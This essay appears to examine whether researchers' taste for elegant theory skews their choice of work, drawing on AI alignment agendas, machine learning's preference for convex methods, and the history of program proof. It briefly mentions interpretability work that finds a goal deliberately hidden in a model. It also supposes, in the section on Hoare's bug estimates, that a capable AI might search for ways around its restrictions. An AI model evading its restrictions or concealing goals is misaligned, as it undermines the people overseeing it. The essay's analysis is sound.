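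If something similar happens in alignment, formal work would impress outsiders who can't follow it, and most practical researchers would ignore it. Mathematically trained researchers should be less impressed, at least by the mere presence of an equation. But Eriksson didn't test the mistake that the critic of agent foundations described, in which people who understand a proof become too confident that its assumptions describe real AI systems. Mathematical training may not protect researchers from that mistake, and it may make it more tempting.

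Neither study measured elegance. Eriksson's equation meant nothing, so nobody could have found it beautiful. His participants were probably impressed by the authority of mathematics, which belongs with prestige in the previous section's account of what draws people to research. When a funder favours a proposal full of theorems, an observer can't tell whether the funder enjoyed the theorems or merely felt reassured by them.

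### The reasons alignment researchers give

Embedded agency is the problem of how an agent can reason and act when it is part of the world it reasons about. In *Embedded Curiosities* (MIRI, 2018), which ends their series on the problem, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant write that intellectual curiosity "isn't the ultimate reason we privilege these research directions". Their main reason is that the usual concepts of agency seem to be wrong, because they stop working once the agent is inside its world. They think AI developers will be in a bad position if they still have these confused concepts when they build very powerful systems. They also doubt that developers will clear up the confusion through ordinary work on making AI more capable, since evolution produced human brains without understanding any of this.

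Demski and Garrabrant don't try to connect each puzzle to a particular disaster. They aren't imagining, for instance, that anyone will write a future AI system in second-order logic. This was a common attitude at MIRI. Ngo recalls in *What just happened?* that in 2015 Nate Soares said the institute's research was guided by the question of what people couldn't solve even if the challenge were far simpler. The question is a reasonable way to find basic gaps in understanding. But many puzzles would remain unsolved even then, so researchers still have a great deal of freedom in choosing which to work on.

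Demski and Garrabrant also defend curiosity on practical grounds. They argue that a researcher who thinks only about impact is tempted to rely on shaky premises to reach a firm conclusion sooner, while a curious researcher keeps returning to the parts that don't make sense. If that is right, curiosity can correct a bias as well as cause one. I find this persuasive as advice for one person's thinking, but much less so as a way to divide a field's effort, because researchers can't judge from curiosity alone when a puzzle has stopped being worth the time.

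Others, like the researcher who denied that there is any true rationality "out there", say they chose their work only to resolve their own confusion. They are also seeking a kind of beauty, since nearly all of Vaidyanathan's scientists said the relief of finally understanding something is beautiful. Critics of elegance don't object to this kind of beauty, because it doesn't favour short answers over long ones.

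The early contributor who called agent foundations "an extremely fun field" came up with the main result about programs that cooperate by proof, and so has more authority than most to say so. The contributor doesn't like overselling the work but loves doing it. In the same 2026 discussion, a former MIRI research associate wrote that they had joined hoping to do mathematics on decision theory but found less of the mathematics they liked than they had expected. They also couldn't keep up with all the emails about saving the world, and they left later that year. This is a rare case in which taste helped decide where someone worked, although the emails evidently mattered too.

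People often mention pleasure and usefulness together. In the 2018 discussion of whether rationality has a compact theory, one commenter called it "fun and fruitful" to look for simple decision theories that work well when agents can be copied. Another commenter, defending the decision to build large language models, called them very interesting as well as a unique opportunity to influence the world. So if fun biases judgement, it could do so in favour of building models as well as developing theory.

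Ngo anticipates the suspicion that he is promoting his own field. He replies that he was fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety, when he worked as a research engineer, a doctoral student in philosophy, a forecaster and a governance researcher. He took it up about two years before writing his retrospective, despite lacking a strong mathematical background. Someone who loved mathematics above all would probably have taken it up sooner. But his praise for the elegance of the greatest theories shows that he treats elegance as a mark of success.

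Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives the most detailed account of a change in taste. In a 2025 podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he recalls finding it extremely depressing to hear that neural networks were black boxes nobody could understand. Then he came across work by Chris Olah, who had found meaningful parts inside networks that process images. Nanda later studied a small network trained on an arithmetic task and found that it had learned an "unexpectedly beautiful algorithm". He began to hope that researchers might understand everything important inside a model.

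Nanda now describes his journey as "from idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism". He thinks aiming for full understanding was worth a try but hasn't worked out very well, because models are too messy. He has become a convert to probes, which are simple statistical tools that check a model's internal activity for a particular concept, and he calls them "really boring". Beauty helped draw him to an ambitious agenda, but he moved away from it once the results disappointed him.

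Nanda's sense of what is exciting changed as well. The research he now finds most inspiring uses interpretability to do a real task better than other methods can, such as discovering a goal deliberately hidden in a model. Perhaps his taste followed the evidence, as McAllister would predict. Or he may enjoy practical success and have come to think it more important for that reason, but he gives a separate argument for it. Researchers easily get attached to the first explanation that fits their results, and Nanda says this happened to him in a paper that later work partly corrected. If a method beats others in a fair comparison, it has done something real even if the explanation behind it is slightly wrong.

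Olah, who co-founded Anthropic and later became Nanda's boss there, speaks about beauty more freely than almost anyone else in the field. He has written that machine learning has the elegance of biology rather than of mathematics or physics, because a simple training process produces enormously rich structure. In a 2024 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he talked about the beauty of neural networks as well as about safety. He said that finding networks dull because they come from simple rules and a lot of computing power is like finding evolution boring for the same reason. Olah clearly has an aesthetic motive, but his taste is for intricate natural objects, so the criticism that alignment researchers want everything to look like physics doesn't apply to him.

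Christiano, by contrast, returned to ARC because of his estimates of risk and the need for a backup. ARC's agenda is among the most mathematical in the field, but the case for it doesn't depend on its beauty.

| Person | Agenda | Main stated reason | Does the person name taste? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demski and Garrabrant | Agent foundations | Developers with confused concepts would be in a bad position | Yes, curiosity, as a helpful secondary motive |
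| Early contributor | Agent foundations | Loves the mathematics and philosophy | Yes, as the main reason |
| Researcher who rejects a "true rationality" | Agent foundations | Wants to be less confused about agency and intelligence | No |
| Ngo | Agent foundations | Deep theories apply far beyond the cases that inspired them | Yes, elegance, as a mark of the greatest theories |
| Nanda | Mechanistic interpretability | Understanding a dangerous system probably makes people safer | Yes, in describing what first drew him in |
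| Olah | Mechanistic interpretability | Safety, and the rich structure inside networks | Yes, beauty, alongside safety |
| Christiano | ARC's heuristic arguments | A backup that could slightly reduce the risk of takeover | No |

These people all chose to discuss their motives in public, so the table can't show what proportion of the field cares about beauty. It does show that some researchers do formal or ambitious work for reasons they would describe as aesthetic, so critics haven't invented the motive. But among these cases, only the early contributor offers pleasure as a sufficient reason, and that person isn't asking anyone for money.

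### Why stated reasons can mislead

Alignment researchers have an incentive to talk about impact because funders want to reduce risk. An applicant who cited the pleasure of the mathematics would probably not be funded. The early contributor can be frank about that pleasure partly because they aren't asking for anything. People who depend on grants may feel it too but not mention it, and after enough applications they may stop thinking of it as a reason for their work.

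Ngo's complaint about marginal reasoning applies to stated reasons too. One of his examples in *What just happened?* is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the internet. He remembers its leader, John Schulman, presenting it as alignment work, roughly on the grounds that a model that can look things up will be more honest. The argument was apparently good enough for several researchers who cared about alignment to join. OpenAI later used much of the project's code in ChatGPT, whose launch Ngo counts among the events that did most to speed up AI development. Someone on the team might have believed the argument about honesty, enjoyed building the system or wanted a career at OpenAI, and in each case would have given the same answer when asked why the work mattered.

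People can also forget what they did, let alone why. While writing about the alignment community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, Ngo went back to an old forum post on the subject and was horrified to discover that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. His explanation is plausible, but he reconstructed it years later, after his opinion of OpenAI had changed. Nanda's memory of being drawn in by beautiful results deserves the same caution, since he was looking back on an ambition he had given up.

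The hardest problem is that people may come to believe that whatever they enjoy is valuable. In the first section's example, agenda A had a value of 5 and an elegance of 1, and agenda B had a value of 4 and an elegance of 3. If a researcher unknowingly adds 0.6 to the estimated value for every point of elegance, the estimates become 5.6 for A and 5.8 for B, so the researcher chooses B. If we ask why, the researcher will honestly answer that B is more valuable and that elegance had nothing to do with it. The funder's scoring formula would give elegance zero weight, and the whole distortion would be hidden in the estimate of value.

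Researchers may also enjoy an agenda because it is valuable. Scientists find moments of understanding beautiful, and a researcher who is making real progress should have more of them than one who is stuck. That researcher's high opinion of the agenda would then be partly justified. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need estimates of the agenda's value from before the researcher began to enjoy the work, or from people who don't work on it. Outsiders' tastes could also bias their estimates, since some of them dislike mathematics.

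Researchers can get around some of these problems by measuring people's dispositions separately from their opinions. *Differences in psychologists' cognitive traits are associated with scientific divides* reports a survey of nearly 8,000 psychology researchers that covered their positions on controversial questions in the field and traits such as tolerance for ambiguity. The traits were associated with the positions, and the associations were also detectable in the researchers' publications. Respondents didn't have to admit that temperament influenced their science. If alignment theorists disliked ambiguity more than other alignment researchers with similar training, that would be some evidence that temperament helps sort people into agendas, though it wouldn't show which group had chosen better.

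No published survey of alignment researchers appears to ask whether they find their work beautiful, whether beauty influenced their choice of agenda, or whether they think elegant theories are more likely to be right. Someone could run one cheaply by copying Vaidyanathan's design, including the neutral title. It should ask separately about beauty as a motive and beauty as evidence of truth, because the physicists he surveyed answered those questions so differently. It should also include people who have left the field.

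A version of Eriksson's experiment would be more informative, because it wouldn't rely on anyone's account of their own motives. Investigators could write pairs of alignment proposals of similar quality and add to one of each pair, chosen at random, a correct and elegant theorem that has no bearing on whether the plan would work. Reviewers would then say which proposal they would fund. If the theorem raised its proposal's chance of being preferred from 50 to 60 per cent, it would take about 200 independent judgements to have a good chance of detecting the effect. Alignment may not have that many grant reviewers, but each could judge several pairs. To separate the effect of elegance from that of mathematical authority, a third group of proposals could include an equally irrelevant theorem that was long and ugly.

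## When machine learning preferred methods it could prove things about

Machine learning has already had a dispute much like the one in alignment. From the 1990s, many researchers turned away from neural networks towards methods with cleaner mathematics, which networks later overtook. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, blames a taste for theory in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He writes that researchers abandoned networks for over ten years because the networks had no theoretical guarantees, despite ample evidence that they worked.

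### What convexity guarantees

Training a model means adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, which is a number that measures its mistakes. A loss L is convex if, for any two parameter settings u and v and any t between 0 and 1,

L((1 − t)u + tv) ≤ (1 − t)L(u) + tL(v).

In other words, a straight line between two points on the graph never dips below the graph, so any local minimum is a global one. Suppose u is a local minimum but v has a lower loss. However small a step we take from u towards v, the right-hand side is less than L(u), so the loss goes down, which contradicts u being a local minimum. A program that keeps moving downhill on a convex loss therefore can't get stuck at a local minimum with a higher loss than the global one.

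Support vector machines have this property. They separate two classes of examples by finding the boundary with the widest gap on either side. A kernel, a fixed measure of how similar two examples are, lets the boundary curve while the training problem stays convex.

Even a tiny neural network has a loss function that isn't convex. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and should return the input unchanged. For an input of 1, the loss is (1 − w₁w₂)². The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have a loss of zero, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), has a loss of 1. If the loss were convex, it would be zero there too. The slope at (0, 0) is also zero in every direction, so a program that started there and followed the slope would never move. Larger networks have a similar problem. Swapping two of their internal units leaves the output unchanged, but averaging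 the weights of the two arrangements usually gives a worse network.

Theorists could also limit how badly a simple model would do on new data. Bloem-Reddy gives the general form of these results, in which the error on new data is at most the error on the training data plus a term for the model's complexity. In one basic version, a researcher picks a model from those that b bits can describe and trains it on n examples. With 95 per cent confidence, the complexity term is

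√((b ln 2 + 3) / 2n).

For a model described in 1,000 bits and trained on 50,000 examples, the bound is 0.083, so the model's error rate on new data will be at most 8.3 percentage points higher than in training. For a network with a million 32-bit parameters, the bound is about 15, or 1,500 percentage points, which is useless because no error rate exceeds 100 per cent.

Convex methods thus came with one guarantee about training and another about new data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) calls the combination clean and "end-to-end". It was elegant in that it was short and very general, though the guarantee about new data holds only if they come from the same source as the training data.

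### Why one laboratory dismissed networks

Rif Saurous, a graduate student in Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT from 1997 to 2002, described the group's attitude to neural networks in a comment that Ngo reproduced in his 2026 retrospective. The group was friendly with LeCun, who would visit and show impressive results, but whenever its members tried to replicate his work, their networks failed to train. LeCun had a "training taste" that they didn't know how to imitate. They came to favour convex methods "because the theory is better and because it's easy to train", and let the two reasons "circularly reinforce each other". Saurous thinks the group's dismissal of neural networks looks very bad in hindsight.

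The circularity matters because ease of training and good theory both came largely from convexity. Suppose, for illustration, a researcher starts with even odds that convex methods are the better path, and convexity should shift those odds to 3 to 1. If the researcher counts the two advantages as independent reasons, each worth a factor of 3, the odds become 9 to 1. Confidence rises to 90 per cent instead of 75, and a visitor's demonstration is much less likely to change the researcher's mind.

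Saurous's and LeCun's accounts agree on the main point, but both are participants' memories. Saurous was recalling events from nearly thirty years earlier, with some help from Claude, and LeCun had been on the losing side. The statistician Leo Breiman complained at the time, in his 1995 reflections on refereeing for NIPS (now NeurIPS), that "everyone wants to be a theorist". He thought machine learning needed scientific inquiry, meaning sensible efforts to understand what is going on, much more than mathematical theory. Among other things, he wanted people to investigate why networks with huge numbers of parameters don't overfit (memorise their training data without learning anything general).

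Breiman's 1995 essay supports the claim that reviewers and authors had a taste for theory. But Breiman also called neural networks machine learning's "current panacea", referring to networks trained by backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust the weights. The taste for theory therefore coexisted with enthusiasm for networks, so it can't have been enough by itself to drive them out.

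Breiman (2001) later made a similar charge against statistics. He estimated that only 2 per cent of statisticians used methods such as decision trees and neural networks, which they judged by how well they predicted. The rest assumed a particular model of how the data were produced. He thought this had led to irrelevant theory and kept statisticians away from better tools and exciting problems. He is unlikely to have disliked mathematics, since he had spent seven years as an academic probabilist before becoming a consultant.

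### How much did taste cost?

Neural networks were difficult to train, and computers were slow. Saurous says the group's mistake became clear only about ten years later, with the arrival of accelerators, which are chips suited to neural network calculations. A laboratory that couldn't reproduce a method had a good reason to work on something else. Its preferred methods were also its best performers, so its members weren't giving up accuracy they knew how to get.

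They also had a sincere but mistaken scientific belief that a function flexible enough to pass through a great many data points would have to swing wildly between them. This is fairly accurate for problems with few dimensions, but with many dimensions the swings can occur where there are no data. The group believed in controlling a model's capacity, though Saurous stresses that it didn't simply count parameters, since its best support vector machines had one parameter for every data point. It also thought the same theory helped explain how brains learn.

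The loss was probably still real, because some of what researchers needed didn't depend on better chips. One example is the rule for how large a network's weights should be at the start of training. If a unit adds up 10,000 inputs of about size 1, each multiplied by a random weight of about size 1, the total will typically be around 100. Dividing the weights by √10,000, or 100, brings the total back to about 1, which stops the signal from exploding as it passes through the layers. Simon and colleagues trace this rule to a 1998 publication by LeCun and others, and note that it follows easily from the central limit theorem. If more people had been working on networks, they might have found and spread such tricks sooner. Nobody can say how many years that would have saved. LeCun's "over 10 years" measures how long the neglect lasted, not how much it delayed progress.

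This example also makes it harder to blame theory, because the rule is itself a piece of theory. In his 1996 thesis, also a work of theory, Radford Neal argued against limiting the size of networks and showed that infinitely wide ones have a simple mathematical description. Theorists could have done more work of this kind, but many preferred to study something else.

### Learning with a table

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, had its own version of this preference. Ngo's complaint about tabular theory, mentioned earlier, is that almost everyone studied agents that could keep a separate entry for every situation. Q-learning is the standard example. The agent stores an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward it will eventually get if it takes action a in situation s. After each step it updates the entry:

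Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent received, s′ is the new situation, γ discounts later rewards, and α sets how far the estimate moves. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the best entry for the new situation is 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The reward plus the discounted future value is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 5 to 10, to 5.5. If the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, and α shrinks at a suitable rate, the estimates converge on the correct values.

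But real problems have far too many situations for this. A grid of just 10 by 10 black or white pixels can show 2¹⁰⁰ pictures, or about 10³⁰, and the agent would have to visit each of them repeatedly.

Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can give sensible estimates for pictures it has never seen. The convergence proof no longer applies, because adjusting the network for one situation changes its estimates for others. Yet the method worked well enough for DeepMind to train agents that played Atari games from the screen. In the 2018 debate about compact theory, Kosoy used this example to show that deep learning draws on algorithms with guarantees, while describing theory's role in deep learning as minor. The tabular setting was therefore a good place to find an update rule. The complaint better fits the people who kept proving things about tables, though even they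 may have had sound reasons to understand the simple case first.

### Alchemy and mathiness

By 2017 neural networks had become the dominant method, and researchers were arguing about how well anyone understood them. At that year's NIPS, Ali Rahimi of Google received an award for a decade-old paper on kernel methods, written with Benjamin Recht. In his acceptance speech he said, "Machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). LeCun found this insulting and wrong. He replied that inventors usually get ahead of theorists, and that sticking to methods because they permit theory is like looking for lost keys under a streetlight.

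LeCun was attacking a position that Rahimi and Recht didn't hold. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), they wrote that the most important part of rigour is "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They wanted controlled experiments, like a physicist's, that isolate why something works, and they thought too many people just tried things until a benchmark score went up. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that "Math for math's sake won't help" and that the real difficulty was explaining the field's methods to newcomers. Breiman had asked for much the same in 1995.

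Rahimi and Recht also noticed a bias among practitioners, who adjust a network's design until the usual training methods can fit it. A faster optimiser may then produce worse results on new data, because the design was never meant for it. Tractability was shaping these practitioners' choice of models, as it had for an earlier generation who picked models whose training they could analyse.

A year later, *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) criticised "mathiness", mathematics that impresses readers without making anything clearer. Early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced postdoc told him that a paper needed more equations. The postdoc didn't approve of this but thought it was how reviewing worked. Steinhardt admits that he put a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" in a paper where it had little relevance to the algorithm.

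Their most striking example is Adam, an optimiser that engineers use to train many neural networks. The paper that introduced it included a theorem about convergence on convex losses, although the paper was mainly about networks, whose losses aren't convex. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong. Adam remained popular because it worked, and Simon and colleagues still list as an open question why it beats simpler methods on large language models.

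Mathiness looks more like a pursuit of prestige, as in Eriksson's experiment with meaningless equations, and none of this shows a love of elegance. A decorative theorem makes a paper longer and harder to read. Simon and colleagues warn newcomers that conferences tend to reward technical complexity and undervalue simplicity, so a researcher who likes short, clear explanations would have to resist the reviewers.

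### What theory explains now

A 2016 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, described in *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, seriously undermined the old approach to explaining why networks work on new data. They gave training images random labels and found that standard networks could memorise them. With ten possible labels, such a network makes almost no errors in training but gets about nine in ten new images wrong, because the labels contain no pattern to learn. A complexity term that depends only on the kind of network and how it is trained must therefore be about 90 percentage points to cover that gap. The term is the same when the labels are real, so the theory could guarantee only that a network would do about as well as guessing, even though networks trained on real labels did far better.

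Theorists then seem to have repeated the earlier mistake with infinitely wide networks before having some success. In the first version they solved, each weight moves so little during training that the network behaves like a kernel method, and its training becomes convex for the usual squared-error loss. But the network never learns new features of the data in this limit, and learning features is much of what makes deep learning useful. Simon and colleagues explain how other theorists found a second limit by shrinking the final layer's weights more as the network gets wider. The other weights then have to change substantially during training, and the network learns features.

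Comparing the two limits led to a practical method for setting the learning rate, which controls how far a network's weights move at each training step. The best learning rate normally falls as networks get wider, so engineers have to search for it again at each size. Under the scaling rules that follow from the second limit, it stays nearly constant, so engineers can find a good value on a small model and use it on a large one. The convenient, provable case was thus an indirect but eventually useful place to start, because people noticed what it left out.

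Theory can also explain some surprising behaviour during training. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature h, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. If η is 0.1 and h is 21, the factor is −1.1, so each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. The steps are stable only while h is below 2/η, which is 20 in this example. When researchers train a network on all its data at once, the steepest curvature typically climbs to about 2/η and then hovers there, although by the simple calculation training should diverge. A more detailed calculation shows that the oscillations themselves push the network towards flatter regions.

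A network's loss falls as a power of its size, the amount of training data and the computation used, but Simon and colleagues say no theory can reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings. They acknowledge that theory still plays little part in the daily practice of deep learning, though they expect a mature theory to play a larger one and to provide foundations for AI safety.

*Quick Paper Review* responds that pessimism about such a theory is nearly universal, including among independent AI safety researchers. Its author, who also wrote the post about Zhang's experiment, wanted much more investment in theory but complained in that post's comments that the new programme had lowered its ambitions so far as to be uninteresting. A few days later, after rereading the literature, the author published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* and conceded that parts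 of the work on infinite networks were much more interesting than expected. Outsiders who dismiss the whole subject are probably too confident, given how quickly a specialist changed their mind.

### How far alignment resembles machine learning

The history of machine learning supports critics of elegance better than particle physics does, because supersymmetry had no neglected rival that later succeeded. Neural networks were available all along, and someone on the other side of that debate has described how a preference for theory helped keep them out. The case is a reason for alignment researchers not to drop a promising method because they can't prove anything about it, and not to count a neat theory and easy progress as separate points in an agenda's favour.

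This history is less informative about whether today's theorists take up too much of the field. Convex methods were popular enough in machine learning to push neural networks aside for years. Only a handful of people work on agent foundations and Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, so even if all of them have chosen badly, little work is lost elsewhere. Experimental work is now the fashionable approach in alignment, and the same history is a reason to worry about neglecting approaches that are out of fashion.

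Machine learning researchers could find out that their preference for provable methods was mistaken, because anyone with a better image classifier could run it on new pictures and count the errors. Eventually the results became hard to ignore. Alignment researchers can test current models, but those tests are a much weaker check on more capable systems. A mistaken preference for theory could therefore last longer in alignment, but so could a mistaken preference for methods that test well. The classical guarantees from learning theory wouldn't help either, because they assume that new data resemble the training data.

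Cryptography may be a closer comparison in this respect. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a theorist's response to Rahimi and LeCun, compares cryptography before Claude Shannon's work and the invention of public-key methods to alchemy. A cipher may have survived every attack so far only because the attackers were weak, so practical success is poor evidence of security. Kosoy pointed out in the 2018 debate that a sceptic in the 1960s might well have called cryptography too messy for theory to be much use. Today cryptographers can often prove that anyone who breaks a protocol could also solve some well-studied mathematical problem. They still can't prove that those problems are hard, but they have reduced the security of many protocols to a few conjectures that a lot of people have tried to refute.

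Cryptographers managed this partly because they could define a successful attack, such as telling apart the encrypted versions of two messages. Alignment researchers have no comparable definition of success. Kosoy thinks precise language for defining "AI safety" would be very helpful even before anyone proves that a system is safe.

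## What program proof promised and delivered

For more than fifty years, computer scientists have tried to define exactly what counts as success for a program and then prove that the program achieves it, roughly as cryptographers did for ciphers. Programs look well suited to this because they are already precise texts that a machine follows step by step.

### A short proof and what it leaves out

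Suppose a bank uses these lines to move money from account a to account b:

```
if amount <= a:
    a = a - amount
    b = b + amount
```

The bank's specification has two requirements. If a starts at or above zero, it must end at or above zero, and the total a + b must not change. The proof has two cases. If the amount is greater than a, the program does nothing, so both requirements hold. Otherwise the new a is a − amount, which is at least zero, and the new total is (a − amount) + (b + amount), which equals a + b. The proof covers every possible amount, which no set of tests could do.

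Suppose a holds 10, b holds 20, and someone enters an amount of −50. Since −50 is less than 10, the program sets a to 60 and b to −30. The payer has taken 50 from the recipient, but the proof is still valid because a is above zero and the total remains 30. The bank forgot to require anything about b. It can add a requirement about b and a matching check to the program, but that may not be enough.

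| What the specification requires | A transfer it still allows | Balances afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| a stays at zero or above, and the total is unchanged | −50 | 60 and −30 |
| The same, and b stays at zero or above | −15 | 25 and 5 |
| The same, and the amount is above zero | 10, entered by the owner of b without permission | 0 and 30 |

A program that never moved any money would also meet all three specifications.

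### What Dijkstra and Hoare hoped for

McCarthy (1989), replying to later critics in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, traces the method to Alan Turing and John von Neumann, who each proved a small program correct. The method deals with loops, which may repeat any number of times. The prover looks for a statement that is true before the first round and stays true after every round. Suppose a program computes n × x by repeated addition. It starts with total = 0 and i = 0, and each round adds x to the total and 1 to i. The statement "total = i × x" is true at the start, since both sides are zero, and stays true because each round adds x to both sides. When the loop stops at i = n, the total must be n × x.

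Robert Floyd described the method in general form in 1967, and Tony Hoare turned it into a set of logical rules in 1969. Hoare hoped that people would one day prove the correctness of a program, the compiler that translates it and the hardware that runs it. Only the reliability of the electronics would then limit confidence in the program's results.

Edsger Dijkstra pointed out that testing can reveal bugs but never prove there are none. In a 1972 lecture he predicted that by the end of the decade, programmers would build the most difficult systems of the day with a few per cent of the labour they then took, and almost without bugs. He also openly valued elegance, which he thought decided whether a program succeeded or failed, partly because people can reason reliably only about programs simple enough to understand.

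### Proof as a social process

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) made the best-known attack on these hopes in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that a proof alone settles little, and that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, restate it, generalise it and use it. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before somebody found the flaw. In a more recent case, an American and a Japanese group obtained contradictory results about the same mathematical object and exchanged proofs, but nobody could discredit either proof. The Japanese group backed down only after a third group's proof supported the Americans.

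Elegance helps determine which proofs get checked. Mathematicians were publishing an estimated 200,000 theorems a year, and nobody could examine more than a few, so they chose the simple and attractive ones. Those theorems then got the scrutiny that exposes mistakes. De Millo and colleagues observed that nobody would ever rush to show a friend a program verification. Proofs about programs get no such scrutiny because they are long, shallow and tedious.

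The critics of program proof thought the proofs were too ugly to be trustworthy, which is the reverse of the usual complaint about formal work in alignment. They also acknowledged that, because of mathematicians' taste for simplicity, any important mathematical concepts that aren't simple will probably never be discovered.

Some of their objections would apply even if people loved reading these proofs. A customer's requirements are informal and a specification is formal, so somebody has to use informal judgement to translate one into the other. Requirements can also be very untidy. The French national railway's payroll program, for example, had to handle more than 3,000 pay rates. A specification is a useful check only if it is written independently of the program, but programmers who find a failure often revise one to fit the other.

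De Millo and colleagues also imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines into an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". The programmer still doesn't know what the program will do outside its intended limits, and may have removed safeguards that seemed unnecessary. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, had already left out special error handling because they expected people to verify every program.

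Dijkstra called an early version of the paper a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who worked on proofs about programs, was more measured. In a note on his 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, he wrote that the paper made excellent observations but offered a false choice between engineers who ignore verification and the most naive advocates of it. He conceded that there were quite a few such advocates.

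### The program and the machine

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer raised a more basic objection in *Program verification: the very idea*. He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that no proof can guarantee what a running program will do, because a running program is a physical process. He concluded that completely reliable verification was impossible even in theory.

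Computer scientists were furious, and a published letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, accused Fetzer of misrepresenting the field's goals. It argued that verification had never been meant to give an absolute guarantee. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, appeals to how well mathematics describes the physical world in general. He argues that if the gap Fetzer saw between a proof and a physical machine made program proofs worthless, an engineer's calculations about a bridge would be worthless too.

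Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, claims to refute the impossibility argument in a few lines. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program meets it, and the proof takes one step. This shows that verification in the bare sense is possible, but also how little "verified" can mean, which was part of what worried the critics in 1979.

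Fetzer's gap does cause real failures. Differential privacy adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can learn much about any one person in the data. The standard proofs are correct for noise that is an exact real number, but computers round their numbers. In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that the rounding in ordinary implementations could let an attacker recover the data that the noise was supposed to hide.

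### Who paid for the work

Ladkin recalls that Fetzer also wanted the US government to stop funding verification. The government had supported much of the research, as the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes in his history *Mechanizing Proof* (2001). Intelligence and defence agencies, above all the National Security Agency, wanted computers that could hold secrets at several levels of classification without leaking them. The US security criteria of the 1980s, known as the Orange Book, required formal methods for the highest rating.

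These agencies had a reason for wanting proofs that was unrelated to beauty. Testers try typical inputs, while a spy looks for the one input that nobody tried. In the funder's formula from earlier sections, the agencies could have put no weight on elegance and still paid for proofs. Military money also went to both sides of the debate. The US Army Research Office helped fund De Millo and colleagues, who thanked the organiser of a Defense Department conference for encouraging them.

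MacKenzie also describes how commercial and official interests stretched the meaning of "proof". Scientists at Britain's Ministry of Defence designed a microprocessor, VIPER, which the ministry promoted as having a proven design. Others who examined the work thought the proof was incomplete. In 1991 a company that had licensed VIPER sued the ministry over its claims, but the company went out of business before a court could decide what counts as a proof.

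### Reliable software without proof

By the 1990s the predicted disasters hadn't happened, and hardly anyone was proving programs correct. Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, set out to explain this. Professional programmers were thought to leave one to ten errors per thousand lines, yet telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines. MacKenzie had found that software errors explained only about ten of several thousand deaths linked to people's dependence on computers.

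Hoare's answer was mostly ordinary engineering. Managers made designers defend their plans before anyone wrote code. Testers used failures to improve the way programmers worked, and programmers built in far more checks than they expected to need. Some telephone systems regularly inspected their own records and reset anything suspicious, which increased the average time between crashes from hours to months.

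Debugging also worked better than theorists had expected. Hoare compared bugs to two kinds of mosquito, a vicious kind that bites at once and a gentle kind that hardly ever bites. People quickly find and swat the vicious ones. If each remaining error would show up only once in 5,000 years, and customers report 100 new ones a year, the system must contain about 500,000 errors. Fixing all 100 each year would take 1,000 years to remove a fifth of them, but customers could live with the rest.

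This reasoning assumes that nobody is looking for the errors that rarely cause trouble. An attacker who finds one of those half a million errors can trigger it every day. A capable AI system that searched for ways around its restrictions would pose a similar problem, so Hoare's history is less reassuring about security or advanced AI than about telephones.

Hoare nevertheless thought theory had contributed a great deal. Programmers used to write code that jumped from place to place. Managers at IBM wanted them to stop, and knew from a theorem by Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini that no task required jumps. Researchers who tried to formalise proofs explained that code without jumps is easier to understand because its proofs are simpler. Theory also led to automatic checks on types of data, which catch many mistakes before a program runs. In these cases practitioners benefited from research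 on proof without proving anything themselves. Hoare estimated that such ideas take about twenty years to reach practice.

Hoare writes in the essay that predictions of doom had become necessary just to maintain a shrinking flow of research funds, and that short-sighted agencies encouraged researchers to claim that one notation or technique was best for everything. He had a theoretical reason for wanting the rival schools to unify their work, but competition for grants was dividing them. Even in a very mathematical field, then, funding can favor different work than taste does.

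### What happened when people tested proved systems

In the 2000s researchers began to verify complete working systems, and others could then check how well the proofs had held up. In 2009 a group in Australia led by Gerwin Klein published the proof of seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof had about 200,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took a little over two person-years. The proof took about 20, including roughly nine spent on tools that later projects could reuse.

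Testing had found 16 defects in the code, and the verification then found 144 more. But Klein's group assumed that the compiler, the hardware, some assembly code and the start-up code worked correctly. In 2018 security researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, attacks that exploit the way processors run instructions before knowing whether they are needed. These attacks made the hardware assumption look much less safe.

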